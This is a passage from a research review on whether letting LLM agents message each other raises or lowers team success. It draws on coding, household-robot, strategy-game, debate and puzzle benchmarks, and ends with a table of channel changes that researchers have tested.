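These results suggest that letting agents talk recovers little of what a team loses by splitting work that needs changes to the same code, though they aren't evidence that talking lowers success in coding. On contradictory tasks, free-form messages closed about 5 points of the 41-point gap between aware but silent open-weight agents and a single agent with both requirements, but on complementary tasks they closed 8 of 14 points.

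Messages helped more on complementary tasks, where agents mainly have to agree on names and data formats, than on contradictory tasks, where their edits collide. This complicates the distinction between where to edit and what to build, because messages should have helped most on contradictory tasks if agreeing where to edit were the easy part. One possible explanation is that the agents in *CooperBench* could often avoid a clash by dividing up the lines. On contradictory tasks they can't divide the lines that way, so one agent has to take over the shared code or the two have to build a joint version.

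### The agents could do their own parts

A lack of coding skill doesn't explain the low success on contradictory tasks. When unaware Opus agents worked in parallel, one agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of tasks and the other's did in 92%. If their failures were independent and their edits always fitted together, the merged program would pass about 63% of the time (0.68 × 0.92), about the same as the single agent's 62%. It actually passed 16% of the time. When the agents could send free-form messages, the same calculation gives 66%, but the merged program passed 20% of the time.

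Mediratta and colleagues also let unaware Opus agents run the final tests for their own requirement as they worked. Each agent then passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the merged program passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with access to both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of tasks.

### Why did the partner's requirement help so much?

When each Opus agent was given its partner's requirement as well as a message channel, 56% of contradictory tasks succeeded, close to the single-agent result and far above the 20% with messages alone. Mediratta and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between 56% and 20%, but that difference, 18 tasks out of 50, is significant (p is about 0.005 even in the least favourable case).

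The two set-ups differ by 36 percentage points. This is surprising, because the missing requirement was only about a paragraph long, and an agent with a channel could have sent it to its partner in its first message.

Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Agents with an ordinary channel were told only that another agent was working in the same repository on "a related requirement". Agents that received the partner's requirement were also told that someone would merge their changes, that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and that they should solve them jointly. They also had a command that let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these could have helped. Giving ordinary talking teams the same instructions, but not the partner's requirement, would separate the effects.

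These agents were much better at deciding who should write the shared code, and named an owner for it in 85% of contradictory runs. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs with ordinary channels to between 15% and 18% (Mediratta and colleagues give slightly different figures in two places). In 15% of runs, one agent implemented both requirements and the other withdrew. This is sensible for two small tasks, but it effectively replaces the team with one agent.

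Even this arrangement didn't solve the Ansible task. A single Opus agent solved it, and so did agents working one after the other, but Opus agents working in parallel failed in every set-up.

### Agents send messages early but read them late

Both agents sent messages in 94% of ParallACT runs. Opus agents usually sent their first message before editing any code, and the conversations covered the contested code or shared interface in 88% of contradictory runs and 76% of complementary runs.

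But about a third of the messages went unread. Most of these, more than a quarter of all messages, arrived after the recipient had finished. Recipients read only 21% to 23% of messages before making their first edit.

The design of the channel contributed to this. Agents had to run a command to check for messages and mostly did so at the start and end of their work, so a message sent in between could easily be read too late to affect the recipient's design. In *CooperBench*, the software put each message straight into the recipient's next prompt. Success didn't improve there either, so late reading can't be the whole explanation, although the models and tasks were different.

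### How an agreement can cause a clash

In 59% of contradictory runs, agents with ordinary channels agreed on specific names, data formats or a division of the work. Their edits still produced a merge conflict in 61% of the runs with an agreement, and only 19% of those conflicting runs passed the tests.

Sometimes the agreement itself led to the clash. If both agents settle on the same new version of the Ansible function and each writes it into its own copy of the code, they have both changed the same lines. Unless the text is identical, the merge software reports a conflict, even if the two versions do the same thing and differ only in a variable name, the style of quotation marks or the order of import statements.

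In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code and neither wrote the joint version. Unlike the agents in *CooperBench* that broke their promises, these agents often tried to keep theirs and failed. Mediratta and colleagues don't report how many clashes talking caused, so these cases show that talking can cause clashes but not that it commonly does.

Contradictory runs with an agreement still passed more often than those without one, 36% of the time against 24%. However, the 36% figure probably includes runs in which the agents had their partner's requirement, since the ordinary channels averaged only 26% success. Without those runs, the benefit of an agreement may be only a few percentage points.

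### Passing on the code instead of talking about it

Opus agents did much better when they worked one after the other without exchanging messages, with the second agent starting from the first agent's finished code. They succeeded on 54% of contradictory tasks, compared with 16% for unaware parallel agents, and used about as many tokens. The second agent could read the code itself instead of having to trust a report about it. It also had only one version of the file to edit, so there was nothing to merge.

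The drawback is that one agent has to wait for the other. With two agents this is tolerable, but a hundred agents would spend most of their time waiting.

Giving the second agent more information about the first agent's work didn't improve the result. In some runs, the second agent could also see a history of the edits. Agents that worked in turns removed at least half of their predecessor's latest additions in 30% of handovers with the history, compared with 15% without it. This may be because, in the transcripts, an agent that saw who had made an edit often took it for a failed attempt at its own requirement and replaced it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

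### Teams with a leader

The agents in both of these studies are equals. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a lead agent gives tasks to workers, who share a workspace. The teams had to rebuild 200 programs without seeing the original code. They could only read the documentation and run the finished program. Hidden tests then compared each copy with the original.

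A worker normally reports to the lead only when it finishes. In one experiment, Samway and colleagues added a tool that let any agent message any other agent that was still working. The silent teams still sent their final reports to the lead, so the experiment measures the effect of additional messages.

Samway and colleagues used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from strongest to weakest. This table covers teams that were given detailed instructions on how to divide the work. The ranges are 95% intervals.

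| Lead | Workers | Rejected messages from workers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 points |
| Sol | Luna | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 points |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 points |
| Terra | Luna | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 points |
| Luna | Luna | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 points |

The additional messages made no clear difference to all-Sol or all-Terra teams, but they lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by 7.1 points with detailed instructions and 4.4 points with minimal ones. These losses were large enough to cancel the benefit of having a team. With detailed instructions, an all-Luna team scored about 40 out of 100 without the tool, which implies about 33 with it, while a single Luna agent scored 37.

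The program rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, usually because they used the wrong field name or addressed an agent that didn't exist. This probably wasted time and filled their prompts with error messages. But it can't explain the whole loss, because Luna workers made these mistakes about as often under a Sol lead, where the team lost only 1.3 points. The lead seems to matter too. A Sol lead replied to 74% of questions from Sol workers, while a Luna lead replied to 9% of questions from Luna workers.

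For the stronger models, the channel seems to have been mostly redundant. In Sol teams with detailed instructions, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead, which would have received each worker's results anyway. Workers sent one another less than one message per task. With minimal instructions, Sol workers typically sent their messages about 80% of the way through their work, shortly before their final reports.

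These results don't transfer directly to pairs of equal agents, which have no lead to combine their work and no final reports. But they show that a message channel can hurt a weaker model when it only fails to help a stronger one. They also suggest that some of the loss can come simply from not knowing how to use the message tool.

### Having the information and still getting it wrong

Agents can also receive all the information they need and still fail to produce a correct answer. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents. A simple problem is to find the largest number in a list when each agent holds part of it, and a harder one is to sort the whole list. The agents could communicate freely, and every agent had to submit the complete answer.

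DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, had an average success rate of 37%. Some failures came from agents submitting too early. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered after hearing from only 28 of them. In 29% of the about 300 runs that the researchers classified, agents received all the data but still calculated the wrong answer. One agent submitted 619 when the correct total was 620.

The agents might have made some of these mistakes working alone. But with GPT-OSS-120B, a single agent that held all the data solved 80% of the hardest problems at the smallest size, while a team of two agents, each holding half the data, solved 41%. The results are evidence that getting the facts to an agent, the main thing a dialogue channel does, leaves much of the problem unsolved. They aren't evidence that talking does harm, because the experiment, like Yadav and colleagues', had no silent teams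 for comparison, and such teams would usually have failed anyway.

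## Can accurate messages lower success by fixing a bad plan?

Two agents can report the facts correctly, understand each other, follow their plan, and still fail because the plan was bad. Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *TEXTCRAFT*, found a likely case in a strategy game. The strongest of their three pairs of models lost 18 of 24 games against a silent copy of itself, although every report the researchers checked was accurate. When the researchers replayed three of the lost games with the bad plan edited out of the conversation, the pair won all three.

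### Two allies against a silent copy

TextCraft is a text-only game on a 32-by-32 grid. Each player mines resources and spends them on workers, buildings and fighters. A team wins by destroying every command centre on the other side. Saving for expansion leaves less money for an army. A new command centre costs 400, as much as eight soldiers, and takes 20 turns to build. It increases income only once workers use it to bring in minerals from a new site.

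In team games, two allied models control separate economies and armies, and each sees only what is near its own units and buildings. Every turn, each model returns a list of orders. If messaging is allowed, it can add a message that reaches its ally on the next turn. Messaging is free in the sense that a message doesn't replace an order, so lost turns can't explain a bad result.

Each talking pair played 24 games on three maps against a silent pair of the same two models, and the teams swapped sides. If talking makes no difference, each team should win about half the games. In the household study, by contrast, the silent and talking teams could both complete a task.

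The pairs came from the bottom, middle and top of a ranking of 18 models in one-against-one games. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point differences between the talking team and its silent opponent in the share of the army past the middle of the map and the share of turns in which both allies fire.

| Talking pair | Won–lost–drawn | False "barracks ready" reports | Army past the middle | Both allies firing |
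|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12–12–0 | 21 of 35 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15–8–1 | 0 of 41 | +15.7 | +8.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 6–18–0 | 0 of 33 | −28.5 | −10.2 |

If talking made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time. So the top pair's loss is probably real, though one such result is less surprising when three pairs are tested. The middle pair's 15 to 8 split could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

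Most of the evidence against talking comes from one map. Astra and Fable lost all eight games on King of the Hill. On the other two maps they won six and lost ten, which is consistent with no effect.

Better models do not always lose more by talking. In Samway and colleagues' coding teams, the message tool made the weakest model perform worse and made no clear difference to teams made up only of stronger models.

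### False reports don't explain the strongest pair's losses

A barracks is the building that produces fighters. Artiles and colleagues checked every unqualified claim that a barracks was ready against the game's record. Of Haiku's 25 claims, 21 were false, while all 10 of DeepSeek's were true.

Haiku's mistakes affected DeepSeek's moves. In one lost game, Haiku told DeepSeek at turn 37 to hold its position, and DeepSeek moved two soldiers to a meeting point to wait for reinforcements. Haiku's first fighter didn't appear until turn 66. Yet this pair did no better or worse than its silent copy, so the false reports either did little harm overall or came with benefits that offset the harm.

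None of Astra's 13 claims or Fable's 20 was false. The check covered only one kind of statement, so Astra and Fable could have been wrong about other things, such as where the enemy was. But it found nothing like the household robots' false reports of finished work.

### Saving while the other side builds an army

In 15 of their 24 games, Astra and Fable made an early plan to save for extra command centres. Across all 24 games, they started two of these centres and finished one. They therefore took on the drawbacks of the plan with almost none of the benefit. In 22 games, they had produced less military than their silent opponents by turn 50.

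The gap was large on King of the Hill, where the pair made this plan in every game. By turn 50, it had produced fighters worth 320 on average, against 541 for the silent pair, and had 334 unspent. Minerals near the starting bases run out around turn 60 on this map, which explains why a second site looked attractive. Saving was so harmful because a team has to build most of its army before those minerals run out.

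But the plan can't explain all the low production. If the pair fell behind in 22 games and had the plan in only 15, it fell behind in at least seven games without the plan. Artiles and colleagues describe other agreements that may have contributed to the team's losses. In one, Fable suggested that each ally defend its own plateau, and Astra agreed to stop all pursuit. In another, the two coordinated an attack that destroyed an enemy command centre, but both lost their bases.

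A plan to save seems to do less damage when only one ally follows it. In one of the six wins, Fable kept producing fighters while Astra saved, and Astra later spent its savings on reinforcements.

It isn't clear why talking would encourage saving, since a silent player can also decide to expand. Each ally may count on the other for defence, or a player may be slower to drop its own idea after an ally approves it.

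Another possibility is that the chat log works as a notepad. A player sees its own messages from the last ten turns as well as its ally's, so a plan it has written down stays in its prompt. In a separate test, Artiles and colleagues gave players a private notepad and had them play against copies of themselves without one. The players with notepads won 61 games and lost 114. If old notes keep a model following an outdated plan, a chat channel could have the same effect even if the ally never replied. Showing silent players their own undelivered messages would test this.

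### Editing the agreement out of the conversation

Artiles and colleagues tested the effect of the agreement by replaying three of the eight lost games on King of the Hill, with the same random seeds and starting positions. A language model read the conversation at every turn. Whenever one ally proposed saving for a command centre, the model edited the other ally's next message before delivering it. It added an objection at the start, removed any support for the plan, and kept the rest.

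In one game, for example, Fable wrote that it would save for a command centre (CC) on a hill. Astra replied that it was securing another hill with two fighters and needed a CC there. The version that reached Fable began "do not save for or build a hill CC" and then said only that Astra was securing another hill with two fighters.

There were 16 such edits over the three games, all between turns 30 and 50. Nobody changed the players' orders or interfered with the silent team.

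| King of the Hill | Games | Wins for the talking pair | Military by turn 50, talking | Military by turn 50, silent | Unspent by talking pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages unedited | 8 | 0 | 320 | 541 | 334 |
| Replies edited | 3 | 3 | 547 | 510 | 170 |

With the edits, the talking pair produced as much military as its opponent and won every game. It also used the channel well, for instance to name targets and time joint attacks. Both allies had targeted 17 of the 56 enemy fighters the talking pair killed, compared with 1 of 24 for the silent pair.

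Artiles and colleagues report p = 0.006 for the difference between three wins in three edited replays and no wins in eight original games. The test treats all 11 games as independent, but the replays repeat three of the eight lost games. The researchers also didn't replay the games without edits, which would have shown how much the result varies by chance.

Even so, luck is an unlikely explanation. The pair lost all eight unedited games on this map, so its true chance of winning one is probably no higher than about 31%. At that rate, it would win three in a row only about 3% of the time.

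### Was it the agreement or the plan?

The edits removed an ally's support for a bad plan and also added advice to the player not to follow it. That is good strategic advice, which can matter a lot in this game.

Artiles and colleagues show this in another experiment, where GPT-5.6 Sol read a weaker model's past games and wrote a handbook for it. One handbook advised GPT-5.6 Luna to skip "a second command center during the standard fight", almost the same advice as in the edits. With that handbook, Luna went from winning none of its games against Sol to winning 60%. The handbook also contained plenty of other advice, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that one instruction.

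The test therefore shows fairly clearly that the plan to expand made the pair lose more games on this map. It doesn't show that agreeing was harmful in itself, since the same willingness to agree might have helped Astra and Fable if they had agreed to attack early.

Three other edits would help separate the two explanations. The first would delete the ally's support without adding an objection. The second would add an equally firm objection to something unimportant, to test whether any disagreement makes the players reconsider. The third would give the advice about command centres to both players in a silent team. If that team improved as much, the benefit would have come from the advice.

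Gong and colleagues used controls of this kind when they reversed the conclusions of messages. Accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of model and task when they made a correct conclusion wrong, and rose in all 11 when they made a wrong conclusion correct. In some tests they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, and this had a significant effect in four of nine combinations.

They also checked whether a second attempt at the question could explain the changed answers. In one comparison, 17 correct answers became wrong after the agent read a message, but only 2 became wrong when it tried again without one.

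The agent copied the message's mistake in 77 of the 82 cases Gong and colleagues examined in which a message turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Explicitly instructing agents to prioritize the evidence didn't help. Astra and Fable may have had similar difficulty disregarding each other's opinions, although those opinions were about what to do rather than what was true.

Other evidence suggests that discussion does little harm when everyone starts with good information. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of four agents did much worse than a lone expert when only one member had the expert information. When all four had it, the teams did about as well as the expert, and slightly better on two of three tasks.

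Playing alone, Astra won 96 of its 100 ranking games, and in 93 of those wins it attacked early and kept up the pressure. Talking to an ally with different habits may have drawn it away from a plan that worked, but nobody has tested this.

### What happened when the allies could talk before acting?

In the main experiment, every message arrives one turn late. Artiles and colleagues also tested a version in which each ally sends a message and both read the exchange before choosing their orders for the same turn. In this version, Astra and Fable won five of eight games on King of the Hill, compared with none of eight with delayed messages (p ≈ 0.03 by the same kind of test).

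If agreeing were itself harmful, making it easier to agree should not have helped. But same-turn chat requires a second model call every turn, which gave the talking players, but not their silent opponents, an extra chance to think. Giving the silent players a second call would show how much this mattered. Five wins out of eight is also compatible with no advantage over silence. Artiles and colleagues don't report whether the pair still planned to save in these games, but they do describe players changing their orders within the turn, for example to send soldiers to an ally's threatened mine.

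### Premature consensus

In research on debates between agents, premature consensus means agreement reached before the agents have checked the answer properly. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for this in debates where agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, while reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each.

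Errors involving consensus became more common in the second round, after the agents had first seen each other's answers. This fits the idea that reading a partner's view can make a mistake harder to correct, but it is only a correlation. Although the model assigning the labels didn't know the outcome, the labels could still have been influenced by whether the answer was right, since quick agreement looks more premature when the answer is wrong.

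Giving agents better evidence seems to help more than reorganising the team. When agents could look up information, failures on two sets of questions fell from 75% to 36%, and premature consensus became less common. Changing the team's size, roles or hierarchy did not significantly affect premature consensus. As in TextCraft, the quality of what the agents agreed on may matter more than how readily they agreed.

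### How strong is the evidence for an "interaction tax"?

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *The Interaction Tax* that agents lose useful variety when they read each other's complete solutions. They write in the conference abstract that the first round of interaction made solutions to open-ended tasks worse 57% of the time, because the agents converged on one answer.

The full paper gives a narrower basis for that figure, which comes from 17 of 30 runs on two mathematical optimisation problems. In each run, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a solution, criticised it as a reviewer, and revised it. Since every role used the same model, these runs can't show that talking makes different models less varied.

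With only 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. The average effect of the first critique wasn't clearly harmful either. On one problem, the mean score barely changed (2.290 to 2.297, where lower is better), and on the other it improved from 0.699 to 0.504. On two problems with strict rules, the first critique never made a solution worse in 30 runs.

Ann and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by comparing interaction with independent attempts by the same models. On a scale from 0 to 1, debate between different models lowered the average score by 0.078, while debate between copies of one model raised it by 0.012. Two other ways of interacting showed the same pattern. But when the models differed, the independent attempts had a built-in advantage because software could pick the best of several different solutions.

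The direct evidence that talking makes agents' solutions converge is weaker than it first appears. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when another model combined the agents' proposals, but these agents never read each other's work. After debates, the distance was 0.312, almost the same as for independent attempts.

### When does a loss of variety matter?

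Varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) gives a formula for this benefit. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If talking makes the k agents behave like only g independent groups, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − p)^g. For example, if two agents each succeed half the time and talking makes them behave like one, the probability falls from 75% to 50%.

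This is another form of the insurance argument for the silent household robots. It applies less directly to TextCraft, where the two allies depend on each other's armies and nobody picks the better of two attempts.

Losing variety doesn't always lower the score, but the two occurred together in *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Teams of five copies of a small Qwen model searched for formulas that fitted data from 100 problems. In some teams, the agents worked independently. In others, each agent read the latest answer from one neighbour in a ring. The ring teams typically tried 2 kinds of formula per problem, while the independent teams tried 8.5. The ring teams did worse on 75 problems and better on 21, and their error was about twice as large on average.

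Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between how much variety a team lost on a problem and how much its score changed, so lost variety may not explain the lower scores. Teams in which everyone read everyone's answers also tried fewer kinds of formula than independent agents, but they showed no clear loss when software could choose the best formula from the whole search. They did clearly worse when it could choose only from the last round. They seem to have found comparably good formulas earlier and then moved away from them.

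Accurate information can also lead agents to test the same options. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, tested teams of 40 agents that had to find a hidden combination of settings. In one version, software passed on every test result truthfully. When GPT-6 Luna agents used more reasoning effort, they crowded onto the options that looked most informative. In one task, the average number of different settings they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Each agent was at least as likely to finish the search as before, but the team needed more communication to rule out wrong answers. Talking therefore helped less, but this doesn't show that silence would have been better.

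The agents' starting points can matter more than who shares with whom. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of one model search a map for high payoffs. Each agent saw the true results of three neighbours. By default, the agents tended to start at the centre, and groups in which results could spread quickly did not earn significantly more than the others.

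He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first location at random. This raised the average payoff by more than three times the difference between the networks. Groups where results spread faster now earned significantly more, presumably because their members had different discoveries to share.

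## When does a dialogue channel raise success, and which repairs have worked?

Talking can raise success a lot when agents can't finish the task without each other, or when they can test what they hear. It also helps when they only have to settle on one of several good options, which can take as little as one word. Some changes to the messages also look useful, but much of the evidence for them concerns conflict or cost rather than success.

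### Household agents that did better with messages

MECoBench is the main counterexample to the household study. It also uses simulated chores, but switching off messages lowered success for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested this way. The table gives success rates for parallel tasks, where both agents can enter every room, and sequential tasks, which require handovers.

| Model | Parallel, one agent | Parallel, silent pair | Parallel, talking pair | Sequential, silent pair | Sequential, talking pair |
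|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 71.9% | 83.3% | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.4% | 86.5% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3% | 58.3% | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 35.4% | 27.4% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Dialogue brings large gains on sequential tasks for three of the four models. A handover works only if the two agents are within two metres of each other, so silent agents have to guess where and when to meet. Without messages, the handover failure rate rose from 32% to 49% with Gemma and from 40% to 90% with Qwen3.5. Silent Qwen3-VL 8B pairs never attempted a handover. Silent agents also tried more often to enter rooms closed to them, about eight times as often with Gemma.

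On parallel tasks, where no agent needs a partner, messages raised success by 7 to 22 percentage points. The smallest gain was seven tasks out of 96 and could be luck. For Gemma, messages only made up for the harm of splitting the work, since the talking pair did no better than one agent.

Fewer conflicts between agents, such as two agents grabbing the same object, can't explain much of this gain. Liu and colleagues found that conflicting actions were rare even in silent pairs, at 1.7% to 3.6% of actions on parallel tasks. Messages lowered Gemma's rate from 2.3% to 1.9%. An episode has at most 60 actions, so this avoids at most about a quarter of a conflicting action per episode, yet Gemma pairs completed 11 more tasks with messages.

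Part of the gain may come from extra thinking. A talking agent reasons about whether to send a message before it chooses an action. Silent agents seem to have skipped this reasoning, since they used about a third fewer tokens per step. Same-turn chat in TextCraft had a similar advantage over silence. Extra thinking alone is unlikely to explain a 65-point gain on sequential tasks, but it could explain a good part of an 11-point gain on parallel ones.

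Messages helped more in larger teams. With Qwen3-VL 32B, talking raised success on parallel tasks by 22 percentage points with two agents and by 38 with four. Each team shares a budget of 60 actions regardless of size, so four silent agents that repeat each other's work soon run out. Silent teams of four succeeded 47% of the time, less often than a single agent.

Larger teams can do worse even when their agents can talk. On 46 coding tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that the success rate of such teams fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

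### Why might the two household studies disagree?

The studies differ in many ways at once, and nobody has varied these features together. Each row of the table is therefore only a possible reason for the different results.

| Feature | Household study | MECoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A message can make the partner replan in the middle of an action | Both agents read all messages before choosing their next action |
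| Price of a message | One turn, or nothing | Nothing |
| Information at the start | The task, but not where the objects are | The task, possible locations and each object's appearance |
| Updates on progress | Only the robot's own map and record | An update before every message and action |
| Limit | 10,000 simulator steps | 60 actions for the whole team, or 80 on sequential tasks |
| Models | Three from 2024 | Four from 2025 and 2026 |
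| Need for the partner | The humanoid can do every action | None on parallel tasks, essential on sequential ones |

The resources that messages use are the least likely reason, because messages that used none still didn't help the household robots. The need for a partner explains why messages helped so much on sequential tasks, but they also helped on parallel tasks.

Newer models may use messages better, but a model doesn't have to be strong to benefit from them. Qwen3-VL 8B completed only 35% of parallel tasks alone, and its pairs still gained 18 points from talking. The contrast between Llama and Qwen pairs on PARTNR suggests that the choice of model does matter, though.

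Timing is a more promising explanation. In MECoBench, an agent learns what its partner intends for the current step before committing to an action, so its partner's message is rarely out of date. The message also arrives between actions, so it can't interrupt one.

Starting information could matter for a different reason. If both agents know from the start that there is a cup in the bedroom, either can mention it accurately before anyone has seen it, while a household robot without this information has to guess.

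Liu and colleagues ran parallel tasks without the location information, but they report no silent pairs in that condition. For Qwen3-VL 32B, adding a talking partner raised success by 22 percentage points when the agents knew where to look, but by only 4 points when they didn't (from 21.9% to 26.0%). Gemma's talking pairs did no better than one agent in either condition. The larger Qwen3-VL 235B gained 1 point with locations and 16 without, so location information didn't consistently increase the benefit of a talking partner.

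The tight limit of 30 actions per agent may be just as important. Silent household robots could duplicate work and still succeed, but under this limit a wasted trip is much more likely to make the team fail.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

A different kind of test supports the idea that messages help most when agents depend on each other. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three agents in ALEM, a survival game with mining, building, trading and combat. Some targets give a reward only if two or three agents act on them in the same step. Others need one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time.

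The game scores this joint work separately from ordinary progress, which the researchers call base reward. The table shows scores on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum, when the researchers removed one part of the agents' equipment at a time.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, base | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
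| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Minimal reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages caused the largest drop in coordination for both Gemini and Gemma, while ordinary progress changed little. The overall score must have fallen too. Judging from the published totals, coordination makes up about 43% of it, so removing messages would cut Gemini's total from 15.4 to about 9 and Gemma's from 8.0 to about 6.

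Agents used their messages to settle what to do together, who should do it and when. Timing came up in 36% of messages from Gemini, which coordinated better, and in 22% of those from Gemma. Timing is probably the most useful thing to discuss in this game, because a joint action fails if one agent is a step late.

A dialogue channel seems to be of little use unless the agents also know which jobs call for coordination. In the main experiment, the prompt gave them the rules for joint work and marked the targets that required it. When Gemma agents had only the rules of the underlying game, their coordination score was 0.7, lower than the 3.8 they scored with the full information but no messages.

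A model can coordinate poorly even with full information and a channel. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score in this setting (11.8) but a coordination score of only 4.2, less than half that of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Tessera and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 without messages, so it's unclear whether the channel helped or hurt it.

### Settling on one option takes little language

Some of ALEM's joint tasks resemble a Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Each player chooses between hunting a hare, which gives a small but certain reward, and hunting a stag, which gives a larger reward only if the others join in. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) had language models play a four-player version. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 48.3% with a channel that allowed a single word.

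One word can help this much because the players need only a reason to expect that the others will join them, not new information about the world. Suppose a hare is worth 1, and a stag is worth 3 to each player if all four hunt it and nothing otherwise. If a player thinks each of the other three has a 50% chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 12.5%. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.375 on average, so the hare is the better choice. If hearing "stag" raises each player's chance of joining to 80%, the chance that all three join is 51%, and hunting the stag is worth about 1.5 on average, more than the hare.

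Agents also need little information to choose among equally good plans. Picking one of M plans takes log₂ M bits. If two robots have to fetch two cups, there are two ways to assign one cup each, so one bit is enough, and one robot can settle it by saying "left". Dividing five jobs between two robots takes only five bits, since there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to do it.

A statement such as "I'll take the left cup" is also easier to get right than a report about where the kettle is, because the robot can make the statement true by taking the cup. This may be why the household robots avoided clashes so well with about four messages per episode, while their reports about the house sometimes ruined the task.

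However, the 48.3% in the Stag Hunt is how often individual players hunted the stag, not how often the group succeeded. If players chose independently at that rate, all four would hunt the stag in only about 5% of rounds. A shared word should make their choices match more often than that.

### Discoveries that an agent can test for itself

Messages about facts can also raise success, at least when the receiver can quickly check whether they are true. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents kept a shared log of their findings, and the team got credit for a level if any of them cleared it.

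The researchers compared these teams with the best of five agents working independently, which is a demanding comparison because the silent agents keep the full benefit of five separate attempts. The talking teams still got further on 18 of the 25 games and less far on 7. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, and the largest loss was 0.85.

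Talking teams solved 8.0% of games completely, against 2.2% for the best of five. All of that difference comes from four games. On one of them, 64 agents working alone all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of their attempts. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve ARC-AGI-3 games easily, so these figures show the effect of talking on a weaker model.)

A simple model explains how a team can beat its best member. Suppose a game has two levels. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Working alone, each takes six hours. If A shares its solution to the first level after one hour, both can start the second, and B solves it two hours later, so the team finishes in three hours.

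In general, let X_ij be the time agent i needs for stage j. Then:

- time for the best independent agent = min over i of (Σ_j X_ij)
- time for the team = Σ_j (min over i of X_ij)

The team is never slower in this model, but the model assumes that sharing takes no effort and that agents keep searching independently after they share. It also assumes that they can tell when a solution works. This is easy in an ARC-AGI-3 game because a working solution moves the player to the next level. A household robot that reads "The kettle is in the entryway" has to go and look to confirm it.

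If there is only one stage, the two formulas are the same and talking has no advantage. This roughly matches the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where agents often can't measure how close they are to a correct result. Two talking agents succeeded 60.7% of the time, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. The difference is only one or two tasks, but there is no sign of a gain from talking.

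Agents also need a generous number of actions for talking to help, because an agent has to explore for a while before it has anything worth sharing. On two ARC-AGI-3 games, five agents each got only a fifth of the usual number of actions. These teams did worse than a single agent with the same total, and on one of the games they never got past the first level.

Given enough time, agents that talk can build on each other's failed attempts. In a task about packing shapes tightly, one agent suggested placing each shape where it would touch the most other shapes, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the message, wrote its own version and made it fast enough to work. A third extended the idea to the walls of the box. Their score of 0.945 beat both the previous record (0.894) and the best of 60 agents working alone (0.883).

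The instructions may account for some of the success. They told the agents to start with different approaches, to adopt a colleague's only after a clearly better measured result, and even then to keep some variation of their own. This is a sensible way to keep the agents from all copying the same idea, but the researchers didn't test teams without these instructions.

### Which changes to the messages have helped?

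Researchers have also looked for better ways to use a channel. The table summarises what they measured, though several of the improvements are only correlations.

| Change | Conflict | Success | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the first message (coding) | Lower | Not reported | Not reported | Correlational |
| Exact lines and files (coding) | Lower | Not reported | Not reported | Correlational |
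| Concrete requests (household tasks) | Not reported | Higher | Not reported | Correlational |
| Shared memory (household tasks) | Lower early on | Higher on parallel tasks, lower on sequential ones | Lower | Experimental |
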